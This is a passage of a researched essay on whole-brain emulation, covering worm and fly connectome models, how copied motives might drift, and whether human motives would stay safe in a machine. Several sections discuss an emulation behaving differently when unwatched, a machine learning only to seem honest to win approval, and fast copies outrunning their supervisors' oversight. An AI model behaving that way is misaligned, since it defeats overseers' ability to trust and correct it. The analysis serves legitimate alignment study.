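The researchers then adjusted the strength of every known connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to match the measurements as closely as possible. The fit improved but remained poor. They also tested mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and related chemicals, which can drift through tissue and act on neurons that share no synapse with the cell that released them. Measurements from these worms matched the wiring somewhat better than those from normal worms, so part of the mismatch comes from chemical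 signals that a connectome doesn't show.

The worms were immobilised, genetically modified and less active than wild ones, so the atlas doesn't record ordinary worm life. The poor fit in the mutants also means missing chemicals can't be the whole explanation. Still, Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, reasonably concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

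Biologists have started to map the chemical signals too. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* compared the neurons that produce dopamine, serotonin and similar chemicals with those that have receptors for them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map for neuropeptides. These maps show which neurons could respond to a chemical, but not how much of it is present at a given moment, which differs between a hungry animal and a full one.

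In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum uses such evidence to argue that copies made from connectomes might lack motivation. He notes that chemicals can modulate every neuron and synapse in the worm, and that a drug can quickly make a person calm or excited, probably without changing any wiring. Supporters of emulation can reply that they will copy the chemistry too. Mandelbaum answers that copying then loses much of its appeal, because the finer the detail that matters, the more they have to know and record.

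The main difficulty would be finding the correct values for each synapse and neuron, rather than storing them. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, a human connectome takes up about 2 petabytes, and another 1,000 bits for the properties of each neuron would add only about half a percent.

Mandelbaum also doubts whether anything can want without feeling, and on one theory of consciousness, only the right biology can produce feelings. This seems less worrying, because a copy that reproduced what the brain's circuits do should still seek food, whether or not it feels anything.

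### What the worm and fly emulations contain

The most complete worm models connect a simulated nervous system to a simulated body that crawls through simulated surroundings. BAAIWorm, one of the most advanced, has fixed synapse strengths, so it can't learn, and it isn't a copy of any individual worm. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models only a core set of neurons that control crawling. Without stimulation, the model's activity settles into a state that favours moving forwards. This tendency is built in, but it isn't a drive like hunger because it doesn't depend on anything the worm needs.

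The best-tested whole-brain model is of a fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, whose voltage *v* follows the equation

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

Here *v₀* is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, *T* is 20 milliseconds, and *g* is the input from other neurons, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each time an excitatory neuron fires, it raises *g* in the neurons it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, and an inhibitory neuron lowers it by the same amount. The team was free to choose only the 0.275 value. The other numbers came from the connectome, predictions of each neuron's transmitter, and earlier studies of flies.

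The model does surprisingly well for how little it includes. Stimulating its sugar-sensing neurons reliably activated a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would discourage feeding, and flies behaved as predicted when the researchers activated those neurons with light.

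The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check against experiments. Most of these predictions came from one screen, in which the researchers activated 106 types of neuron and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model got 101 of the 106 right, but only 14 types moved the proboscis, so always guessing "no movement" would have got 92 right. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84%, which is probably the fairer figure.

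The fly and worm results are compatible. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether neurons in two well-studied pathways from sensation to movement would respond, while Randi and colleagues tried to predict how much each neuron across most of the worm's head would respond.

The simulated fly still has no appetite. Shiu and colleagues state that their model leaves out internal states and long-range neuropeptides, and it has no rule for learning. Both *v* and *g* fade within a fraction of a second, so they can't record a meal eaten an hour ago. Neurons in the model also never fire unless something drives them, so it can't include a hunger signal like that of TH-VUM. The review *Behavioral Modulation by Spontaneous Activity of Dopamine Neurons* reports that this neuron fires spontaneously, and more so when the fly is starving.

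An experimenter can partly imitate hunger in the model by driving the sugar-sensing neurons harder, but then the experimenter decides when the fly is hungry. Raising the rate from 10 to 200 spikes a second increases the number of neurons that respond from 45 to 455.

The model wrongly predicted that a type of neuron called Usnea has no role in extending the proboscis. When the researchers blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in just these neurons, the effect was the same as silencing them. Usnea therefore probably works through neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

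In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks, rubs its front legs together and drinks from a bowl. Futurism reported that the simulation joins a brain model based on Shiu's to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The company's co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, called it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, and said that going from fly to mouse is now a question of scale rather than kind.

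These are the company's own claims. Shiu works for Eon, owns shares in it, and co-wrote the 2025 report on the state of emulation, so that report isn't independent either. Futurism's figure of 95% accuracy matches the screen alone, not the paper's overall 91%. The video also can't show how much of the movement comes from the copied wiring and how much from the software that moves the body. A good independent check would be to shuffle the connections, as Shiu's team did, and see which behaviours disappear. A fly that drinks when its simulated mouth touches sugar has shown a reflex. To show a motive such as thirst or hunger, it would have to drink eagerly when empty and stop when full.

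By September 2026, hobbyists were running simulated fly brains too. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026), a blog post, describes a version for the video game with 176,422 neurons, taken from a newer connectome of a male fly. Its wiring fits in a compressed file of about 23 megabytes. It uses the same simple kind of neuron and omits neuromodulators and learning. Pinheiro, a physics writer, reports that programmers have also connected such models to the shooting game *Doom* and to trading bots. Flies have no motive to trade bitcoin, so when one of these programs does, the goal must come from how programmers connected it to the market.

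### From milliseconds to weeks

A copy can be right over a few seconds and wrong over a month, because different processes in the brain work at different speeds.

| Timescale | What changes in the brain | What the copied cook would lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Voltages and firing | All behaviour |
| A fraction of a second to seconds | Synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use | Probably some of her timing in speech and movement |
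| Minutes to hours | Longer-lasting changes in synapses, and shifts in neuromodulators | The ability to remember tonight's orders, or to get hungry during service |
| Days to weeks | Synapses that form or disappear, and slow shifts in hormones | The ability to grow fond of a new apprentice, or to tire of the job |

Most emulations so far include the first row and fix the strengths of the synapses. A copy of the cook built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would keep its learned desires and be unable to change them. Fixing the synapses sets the learning rate α to 0 in the rule from the dumpling example, so if the copy values a certain fishmonger at 5, the value stays at 5 even if he sells it bad fish every morning.

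Adding learning creates the opposite danger. Suppose a good evening at the restaurant is worth +1 and a bad one −1, and six evenings out of ten are good. If the cook learns equally from both, the job's value to her settles at around 0.2. Now suppose the copy has a small error in its learning rule, so that α is 0.10 after a good evening but 0.15 after a bad one. Its value stops changing, on average, when

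0.6 × 0.10 × (1 − V) = 0.4 × 0.15 × (1 + V)

which gives *V* = 0. The copy starts with exactly the cook's wish to work, loses more than half of it in the first six evenings, on average, and ends up indifferent. Real brains don't run on one learning rate, but the example shows why a perfect result on the first day proves little about the second month.

The effects of drugs and sleep loss give a rough idea of what such errors would do to a person. Antidepressants that act on serotonin change how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety, impair the ability to form memories, and lack of sleep disrupts memory consolidation. By contrast, people who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. This suggests that moment-to-moment thinking tolerates a good deal of damage, while learning and mood are sensitive to small changes in chemistry. A copy with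 slightly wrong rules for how synapses change would then probably be coherent and recognisable, but its learning, moods and personality would drift as if it were on long-term medication.

Genetic differences support the same conclusion. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, cite COMT, a gene for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant is associated with better working memory. Hundreds of other genetic differences have tiny effects on test scores, and they warn that small inaccuracies in a copy could add up in the same way.

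The comparison with drugs is partly reassuring, since people on antidepressants usually go on loving their children. But regulators and doctors have already screened out the drugs with the worst effects, and nobody will have screened the errors in a copy. A wrong rule might also push a copied brain into states that no living brain can reach, and we can't learn about those states from experience with drugs.

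The rules for how synapses change would be hard to get right. Researchers would need to look at a synapse repeatedly in a working brain to see how it changes over a week, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. They can study neurons in a dish instead, though they don't know how well the results apply to a person learning to run a kitchen. If the rules are much the same in everyone, scientists may have to work them out only once.

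### Hormones and the rest of the body

Some of the chemistry that affects motives comes from outside the brain. Mandelbaum points out that the connectome doesn't capture steroids from the adrenal glands and sex organs, such as cortisol and testosterone, which influence aggression. He still considers the lack of a body a small obstacle. If engineers could reproduce an entire brain, he argues, they could surely supply something like the senses, movement and objects to interact with.

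Others think the body matters much more. When Byrnes pointed out that lifelong quadriplegics can love, one critic replied that a digital copy would soon lose interest in love, because people love partly out of a need for comfort and care, and something that can't easily die needs less of both.

Byrnes's example is good evidence that love doesn't depend on moving about or feeling one's limbs, but it doesn't show that the rest of the body is dispensable. A person paralysed from birth still has a beating heart, a gut, and blood that carries sugar and hormones to the brain. Testing whether those signals matter would require someone whose hypothalamus had never received any of them, and no such person could survive. So the copied cook could probably do without legs, but her simulated body would need to give her brain realistic levels of the chemicals its circuits respond to.

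The critic also argued that a copy of someone on a constant cocaine drip would have different values, even though the brain was the same. Byrnes takes this as evidence that the mind does come from the brain, since cocaine changes how the brain works. He compared it to throwing an engine into the sea, which would change its torque without showing that torque comes from somewhere else. He seems right, but the wrong chemistry, like a simulated stomach stuck at "empty", could still change what a correctly copied brain wants.

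A copy might also change because her situation has changed. If the cook learns that she has backups, she may worry less about fire. That would be a response to her new situation, like losing interest in overtime after inheriting a fortune, and not a copying error. Linssen and Koene expect needs, desires and goals to shift after a person leaves a biological body, so an observer who notices a change will have to work out whether the copying or the new situation caused it.

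### Filling the gaps with machine learning

No team will be able to measure everything that a copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody has yet recorded nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at single-neuron resolution. An obvious remedy is to have a computer adjust the unmeasured values until the model behaves correctly.

The danger is that the computer will find numbers that work but differ from those in the brain. Suppose the team doesn't know how the cook's synapses change overnight, so it trains that part of the model until the copy runs a good service the next day. Many learning rules would achieve this. Some would preserve her patience with apprentices and others would erode it, but the training wouldn't favor the first kind because it measures only the service. Usefulness is much easier to score than likeness to a particular person. The copy could resemble the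 cook for half a minute at a time, yet become less human over weeks as the invented rule changes the rest of the model.

Training on her behaviour would help, but only if the model contains the right parts. For example, hungry flies might extend the proboscis 80% of the time and full flies 20%. If a model is fitted to recordings of equal numbers of each and has no variable for hunger, its best single answer is 50%, which matches the average but is wrong for every fly. Randi and colleagues met a similar limit when they adjusted the worm's known connections and still couldn't reproduce its signals. Adding connections that the worm doesn't have might have improved the fit, but it would have made the model less like a worm.

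Some uses of machine learning carry much less of this risk. A program that traces neurons through microscope images can make mistakes, but people can check its work against the images. Adjusting a model to match how individual neurons respond to stimulation is also safer than training it to do a job, because it constrains the mechanism as well as the result. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that combining training with knowledge of a circuit has shown some promise. She said the challenge is to do this for a whole brain, when nobody knows what most of its circuits do.

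### Testing whether the motives survived

Researchers don't agree on what would count as a good enough copy. Linssen and Koene define *fidelity* as how closely the model's behaviour matches the original person's, and propose measuring it with a large battery of tests. Some of these tests would compare patterns of firing, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. This can expose purely technical faults, such as neurons firing together when they shouldn't because the simulation's time steps are too long. Other tests would cover memory, planning, language, motor skills, social understanding and the person's own memories.

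A copy should match the original's test profile rather than score highly, so a copy of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient. Most of the tests they describe measure what a person can do, and Elliot did well on many such tests. A copy could pass them and still want different things from the original.

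To test motives, researchers would have to change what the copy needs and see whether its wants change accordingly. The salt-lever experiment could be adapted for an emulated rat:

1. Train a living rat to expect disgustingly salty water after one lever appears, and nothing after another.
2. Scan its brain before it has ever been short of sodium.
3. Run the copy in a simulated body, lower its sodium, and show it both levers without giving it any salt.

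If the rat's motives have survived, the copy should approach the salt lever the first time it appears and ignore the other one. A model with the right wiring but no internal states would keep avoiding the salt lever. So would a model trained only to imitate the rat's past behaviour, because the rat had always turned away from it.

For the cook, the team would need to find out what she will give up to get other things she wants. They could test whether the copy works harder when the meal is for people she cares about, and whether she still sends back bad fish when it costs her money and nobody is watching. Asking her isn't enough, because language models can rank outcomes consistently and then make no extra effort for the ones they rank highest. The tests should also include situations that nobody used in building the copy.

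The team would also need a baseline, because people aren't perfectly consistent. Suppose the cook answers 200 questions about real choices, gives the same answer to 90% of them a month later, and agrees with other cooks on 70%. A copy that matches her on 88% has probably kept her preferences. One that matches her on 72% may be a decent cook, but it shows little sign of her particular preferences, since other cooks agree with her about as often. Because scanning would destroy her brain, the team would have to collect all her answers beforehand.

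Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests straight after the upload, before the copy's new circumstances have had time to change her. This is the best time to detect a bad scan, but a bad learning rule is hardest to detect then because its effects build up over weeks. The team should therefore repeat the tests for months and compare any drift with the changes in living people whose circumstances have altered just as drastically, such as those who become paralysed or emigrate alone.

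An emulation allows experiments that are impossible with a living person. Researchers can record every simulated neuron, restart the copy from the same moment and change one thing at a time. If they turn off the hunger neurons in the hypothalamus, the copy's interest in food should fall, then return when they turn those neurons back on. If its interest doesn't change, something else is making the copy ask for food.

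This will be harder to do for the fast day. Nobody knows which neurons to turn off to make her stop believing she should go without food, or how many months of keeping the fast would show that she still believes it.

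## Whether human motives would be safe in a machine

If the tests go well, and the copied cook gets hungry, keeps the fast day and sends back bad fish, the team has a machine with the motives of a decent forty-year-old woman. Its safety then depends on how human motives work in conditions no human has lived in.

### The case that human motives are good enough

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently humanlike machines probably are too, and that if people aren't, we are in trouble whatever we build. He takes this as a reason to start from human drives, but not to copy them uncritically.

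Human wants also limit one another. The cook wants a full dining room, but she doesn't pursue it at the expense of everything else, because she also wants sleep, friends and the respect of her suppliers. Byrnes fears that a powerful machine with sympathy as its only social drive would maximise pleasure, perhaps by strapping everybody to tables on heroin drips. Most people wouldn't do that to a friend, even if she would enjoy it, and Byrnes thinks this is partly because the desire for approval leads people to respect what others want. A copy of the cook that kept only her sympathy could therefore be more dangerous than one that also kept her desire for approval.

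If a machine with human motives went wrong, it would probably do so in ways we recognise. People know what envy, greed and resentment look like and have invented audits, contracts and courts to deal with them. They have no comparable experience with a machine whose only goal is, for example, to count grains of sand.

Billions of people have grown up with these motives, and none of them has ended the world. That is evidence that the motives are safe, but it comes from people who each had one body, thought at roughly the same speed, and lived among others who could stop them.

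### Choosing whom to copy

People also vary greatly in how much they care about others. Clinicians use the term *psychopathy* for a pattern of callousness, lack of remorse and, often, impulsive or criminal behaviour. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled earlier surveys and estimated that about 1.2% of adults meet the standard of the most widely used clinical checklist. Psychopathy is almost unrelated to intelligence. A 2019 meta-analysis by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.07 between the two.

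Researchers haven't agreed on what causes psychopathy, but genes seem to matter. Viding and colleagues (2005) compared seven-year-old identical and fraternal twins, and attributed to genes about two thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest. Hyde and colleagues (2016) followed 561 adoptive families and found more callous behaviour in toddlers whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour, even though those mothers had little or no contact with them. Upbringing matters too, since frequent praise and encouragement from the adoptive mother weakened this link.

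Many brain-scan studies have reported unusual amygdalae, frontal lobes or striata in psychopathic offenders, but the evidence is less consistent than people often suppose. Jalava and colleagues (2021) found that reviews of this research tended to cite the positive results and omit the negative ones. Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 psychopathic offenders films of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting each other. The offenders' brains responded less than those of other men, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt. This suggests that the relevant circuits may be present but underused.

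This is a small study, and a brain response isn't the same as concern. But if the finding is right, engineers could copy the circuits for sympathy perfectly and still get a machine that seldom uses them. Byrnes similarly argues that ordinary people constantly and mostly unconsciously "decide" whether to empathise with someone or shut them out, depending partly on which feels better.

Screening the people whose brains are copied would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Suppose 1% of candidates are dangerous, and screening rejects nine out of ten of them and nobody else. About one in 1,000 of those who pass will still be dangerous. A company that hires 1,000 of them should expect about one dangerous employee, whom the others may notice. If it instead makes 1,000 copies of one person who passed, there is about a 99.9% chance that none are dangerous and a 0.1% chance that all are. The expected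 number is the same, but if the copies are dangerous, there are no safe colleagues to report the problem.

### Power

Even a kind person might change if she became much more powerful than everyone around her. The most famous evidence for this, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is poor. Students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but Le Texier (2019) showed from the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards. When Reicher and Haslam ran a prison study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority.

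Laboratory studies of power have had mixed results. Galinsky and colleagues reported in 2006 that people who had just recalled having power over someone were worse at taking another person's point of view. Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated one of these experiments with 2,696 students and 737 people online but did not find the effect. Writing about a memory of power may be too weak to change how anyone behaves.

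Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave people actual power over money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would receive, and could raise their own pay by reducing the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders took more of these antisocial options when they had more followers or more choices. In a second study, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. The sums were small, and a leader in a laboratory game is far from free to do whatever she likes. Still, these experiments are better evidence than the memory studies, and they suggest a gradual change that a single test at the start would miss.

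Byrnes went back and forth on whether decency would survive extreme power, and he presents his doubts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A vastly more capable mind could find lies that nobody would catch, so it would lose this restraint. The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. On this view, he is protecting his pride in being honest, which doesn't depend on anyone else's power. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but not automatically.

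His optimist thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through thirty years of great power in Singapore. But Lee's government held the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh without trial from 1966 to 1989, which may count against that view.

The team will find it hard to tell which kind of honesty the cook has. She doesn't overcharge drunk customers, but that could be because of pride or because one of them might check the bill in the morning. Leaving the copy alone with the till won't settle the question, because once the copy knows she is an emulation, she can never be confident that nobody is watching. Somebody may be recording every neuron she has.

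### A thousand times faster

A copy might run faster than a human brain. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes notes that silicon chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if a brain-like machine were 10,000 times worse than the brain at working in parallel, it could run 1,000 times faster than a person. He warns that the real figure could be much lower or higher.

At 1,000 times human speed, a question that takes her supervisor ten seconds to ask lasts nearly three hours for the cook. If he goes home for the weekend, he leaves her alone for five and a half years. He can't supervise her in any ordinary sense or have a friendship with her. She could have other fast copies for company, but she would learn her norms from them, and any beliefs the copies formed about people would have years to develop before he returned.

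Speed could also affect whom she cares about. To her, a man crossing the room would look almost motionless, and his voice would be far too low and slow to sound like speech. If sympathy depends on innate "person" detectors, as Byrnes thinks, she might stop feeling it for him even though she knew he was a person, so the team should probably slow her down whenever she deals with people.

Byrnes describes the more general problem as getting the right *moral circle*. People disagree about whether to care about flies, and some change their minds about bees after reading a blog post. A machine might leave humans out of its moral circle, or include teddy bears and spend resources on their welfare.

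### Which copies multiply

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, tries to predict a society of emulations, which he calls "ems". He expects employers to copy the most productive people many times, so that most ems descend from fewer than a thousand humans. In his forecast, competition drives ems' wages down to roughly the cost of running them, and many ems are short-lived copies that finish one task and then end or retire to a slower speed. Hanson expects ems to be unusually able and hard-working, but to keep recognisably human feelings because nobody will know how to redesign a mind much.

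If he is right, the motives of a typical human matter less than the motives of people whom employers like to copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that employers would especially favour a willingness to be deleted. A company could save the cook at her most alert, start a copy from that moment whenever it had a short job, and delete the copy an hour later. It would never pay for hours when she was tired, bored or asleep. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold, but only if the copies cooperate. He calls a group of related emulations a *superorganism* if they are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

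Motives that people already have could lead a copied brain to accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country.

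Selection can then do the rest. Suppose only 1% of emulations are willing to be deleted, but in each round of hiring their numbers grow 10% more than those of the others. After *n* rounds, the ratio of willing to unwilling emulations is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

Copies that don't mind dying make up about half the population after 48 rounds and 99% after 97. If companies hire once a week, 97 rounds take less than two years. Even if every copy kept its original motives perfectly, the population would have changed from one where most copies want to live to one where most don't mind dying.

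Shulman gives an example of why this could be dangerous. Two countries have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would consider that loss a catastrophe, but a superorganism that can replace its members from saved files may find it acceptable.

Shulman also sees advantages in copies that always restart from the same saved state. Their values have no time to drift, so rival countries could use joint teams of them to check that each country was keeping a treaty. But a dictator could use the same method to create a police force whose loyalty never wavers. Shulman suggests selecting and testing the earliest emulations very carefully, since later ones may descend from them.

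Shulman's argument depends on fierce competition and weak regulation. He expects countries that restrict copying to fall behind those that don't. That seems plausible if emulations can double an economy every few weeks, as he supposes, but much less so if they are slow and expensive. Hanson replied at length in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, which connects the paper with its publisher's expectation that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Byrnes expects similar competition among brain-like machines not copied from a person, with "ruthlessly competitive, selfish" versions tending to replace joyous and generous ones.

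Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, pay more attention to timing and computer security. They think emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Chips have become much faster since then, so some of that advantage has gone. They also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. On security, they regard emulation as comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if thieves can easily take it. An emulation is also a file, so even if a careful team raises the cook's copy well and treats her kindly, someone who would do neither could steal it.

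In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon concludes that emulation may help people build safe AI but is not a stable end point. That seems right even if every copy starts out kind, because so many of these dangers come from what people would do with copies.

### Turning some motives down

If human motives are mostly good, engineers could perhaps keep the good ones and weaken the rest. Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that developers might adjust an emulation's motives with the digital equivalents of drugs. He leaves open whether they could do this precisely enough to keep the emulation safe as it became far more intelligent. Byrnes would leave out rage, teenage rebellion and the lust for power, and he hopes engineers could strengthen compassion, perhaps beyond the level of any living human.

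Drugs that people already take show what can go wrong. Dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, help people with Parkinson's disease to move. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) interviewed 3,090 patients about four kinds of compulsive behaviour:

| Behaviour | Patients affected |
|---|---|
| Buying | 5.7% |
| Gambling | 5.0% |
| Binge eating | 4.3% |
| Sex | 3.5% |
| At least one of these | 13.6% |
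| Two or more | 3.9% |

Of the patients who took a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of those who didn't. If the four problems were independent, only a little over 1% of patients should have had two or more, but about three times that many did. Some patients may be more vulnerable or take higher doses, but several motives do seem to share something that the drug affects. Doctors who prescribe it for stiff limbs don't intend to change patients' interest in gambling.

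An engineer could alter an emulation far more precisely than a drug alters a brain, because she could change one group of simulated cells and leave the others alone. Even that precision may not be enough to change one motive without affecting another. Lee and colleagues (2014) used light to activate one group of neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice. Weak stimulation made the mice mount other mice, and stronger stimulation made them attack. An engineer who silenced those cells to make a copy peaceful might also change its sexual behavior.

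In humans, a trait that people want to remove may share a source with one they want to keep. Byrnes traces both the wish for status and pride in being honest to a drive he calls Approval Reward. If the team weakened that drive to end the cook's jealousy of a rival restaurant, she might also stop caring whether her menu was accurate about where the fish came from.

Byrnes's more promising idea is to keep the drive and influence what it attaches to. A machine that wants a particular supervisor's approval may learn only to *seem* honest, since that is what earns the approval. He would rather start with something the machine enjoys for its own sake, such as understanding a confusing problem, and let it come to admire people who share that pleasure and take pride in being like them. He thinks something like this explains his own scruples about honesty. But he hasn't worked out the mechanism, and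 his pessimist is terrified of relying on anything so convoluted.

The team could test such changes on one copy, compare it with an unedited one for a simulated year, and delete it if it became cruel. Shulman expects most experiments that alter an emulation's software to leave it impaired or mentally ill. A small change to one drive could also have no visible effect until a new situation made it decisive, as in the example of the nine tins. The team would therefore need many trials, each run on somebody who thinks she is the cook.

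### What the copy is owed

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that making such a machine safe could seriously wrong it. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers run her for millions of subjective years before she can think coherently. They then trick her into believing she has escaped, to see what she will do. If she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her and try again. They attach fear or stress to unwanted thoughts until she stops having them. She does paperwork best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so they keep returning her to that moment.

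Almost everyone would condemn this if Emma were a biological human. Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs, among them deception, brainwashing, constant surveillance, imprisonment, unpaid work and the destruction of unwanted copies. They add that a mind with such a strange history might suffer in ways that humans can't imagine. They argue that common safety methods lead naturally to each of these wrongs, and that developers would have to avoid or justify all of them. They don't claim that developers will treat a typical emulation like this, or that nobody could align one ethically.

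Emma might not be conscious, but Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on present evidence, to put the chance that she has interests like ours below 1%. The company puts her through about 10 million subjective years at one stage of testing. A 1% chance that somebody lives through them is equivalent, in expectation, to 100,000 years of a person's life. Even without relying on expected values, 1% is a high risk, and nobody would allow an airline to take it with each passenger. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be conscious even if its builders try to prevent it.

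Another reply is that human safety comes first. We confine people with dangerous infections even though they have done nothing wrong, and an untested emulation might be more dangerous than any infection. Bradley and Saad answer that the company can't plead self-defence against a danger it chose to create. This is a good reason not to create Emma, but it doesn't settle what to do once she exists. Bradley and Saad don't recommend releasing her untested, and they want developers to delay building such systems until they have solved these problems.

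A company might say that a less scrupulous rival will build emulations if it doesn't. Bradley and Saad point out that if every company reasons this way, they all create the race that each of them fears. The company also can't make up for the harm by giving Emma a pleasant life afterwards. Bradley and Saad borrow the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that having once supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to steal $1,000 from her. And a happy final version of Emma can't compensate the earlier versions that the company deleted.

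One reply is that engineers could give the emulation wants that its work would satisfy. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to long for its mission of plunging into the Sun. It knows it was designed this way and joyfully approves. If building Sun Probe is acceptable, perhaps making an emulation that loves filing tax returns is too. Bradley and Saad respond that engineers can't write such values into Emma from the start, so they would have to reshape her existing mind with the methods in dispute. They also think she should have the chance to reflect on her values and change them, and she might then stop wanting to do the work.

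That response is much stronger against editing than against careful selection. Unlike Emma, who can't consent to the process that creates her, the cook can consent before she is scanned. The team could explain its plans, and she might agree to let it test and temporarily deceive her copy, and reduce the temper she has been trying to control for years. Her copy would remember agreeing. People already take medicine to weaken unwanted desires, and a drug that helps an alcoholic stop drinking doesn't wrong him if he asked for it. Reducing the cook's temper at her request seems much closer to this than to brainwashing.

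But when she agrees, she can't know what it is like to be an emulation, and the copy may change her mind on the first day. If the team then edits away the change of mind, it is no longer relying on her consent. The team would also have to decide whether the original may agree to end the life of a copy who wants to continue. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a report on a paper by Sandberg, lists as an open question what happens if someone "kills" one version while others keep running.

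The team can't easily answer the objection by making the copy less human. Removing whatever makes her plausibly a person may also remove the motives that were supposed to make her safe. Bradley and Saad note that a less humanlike mind is also more likely to suffer in ways that nobody recognises.

Treating the copy badly would be dangerous as well as wrong. The cook's human motives make her loyal to people who are honest with her and slow to forgive those who aren't. If the team falsely tells her a hundred times that she has escaped, and she finds out, she will have reason to doubt the team even when it tells her the truth.

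## Which research the different views recommend

A team that takes these dangers seriously might decide not to scan the cook. The research it should fund instead depends on where it thinks her motives come from.

If a faithful copy keeps human motives whether or not anyone understands them, the obvious project is still to copy a whole person, but more carefully. If Hawkins is right that a neocortex has no goals of its own, the team can build a cortex-like learner and give it tasks, without copying a person. If Byrnes is right that innate circuits decide what a brain-like learner wants, the team should find out how those circuits produce sympathy and pride, and build similar ones into a machine. And if AGI will grow out of today's language models, the team can try to make those models safe instead of studying brains.

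Progress on one of these programmes can make another more dangerous, and this is the main objection to copying a person.

### The parts that arrive first

Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as software that would be human-aligned "simply by being based directly on human brains". The thirty researchers who met in Oxfordshire that May wanted to know whether a concerted effort could produce such software before anybody built an unaligned AGI. The organisers thought this strategy would work only if AGI was not about to arrive, if effort could greatly speed up emulation, and if speeding it up created no new dangers. They reported no consensus on whether the neuroscience would create one such danger by helping people build AGI without making it safer.

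Bostrom had raised this concern in *Superintelligence*. Researchers trying to emulate a brain will learn a lot about how brains work, and other people may use that knowledge to build a machine that learns like a cortex but has no human motives. He thought such brain-inspired AI might be especially unsafe. So someone who wants emulation to come first may still have good reason not to fund it, if the funding is more likely to produce brain-inspired AI. Even if emulation did come first, people or emulations would probably later build other kinds of AGI, so the world would face two risky transitions.

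Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Suppose that AI designed from scratch carries a 30% risk of disaster. Getting emulation first would lower the total to 20%, counting both transitions, while getting brain-inspired AI first would raise it to 40%. If a push for emulation has a probability *p* of succeeding and a probability *q* of producing brain-inspired AI instead, it changes the risk by

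10 × (q − p) percentage points

If *p* is 0.05 and *q* is 0.3, the push adds 2.5 percentage points of risk, even though emulation is the safest of the three technologies.

By 2026, some people who work on AI safety were arguing that emulation research does harm by default:

1. A brain has many parts and processes, and some are much harder to measure and model than others. Researchers will therefore approach a full emulation gradually.
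2. Well before they can copy a person, they will be able to copy some of what makes people capable.
3. A partial copy can be useful with many parts missing, but it needs nearly all of them to have humane motives.
4. AI companies are good at turning partial results into products, and can train a model to make up for whatever is missing.
5. So unless the research goes all the way, its main result will be more capable AI without human motives.

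On this view, solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problem leaves the world worse off.

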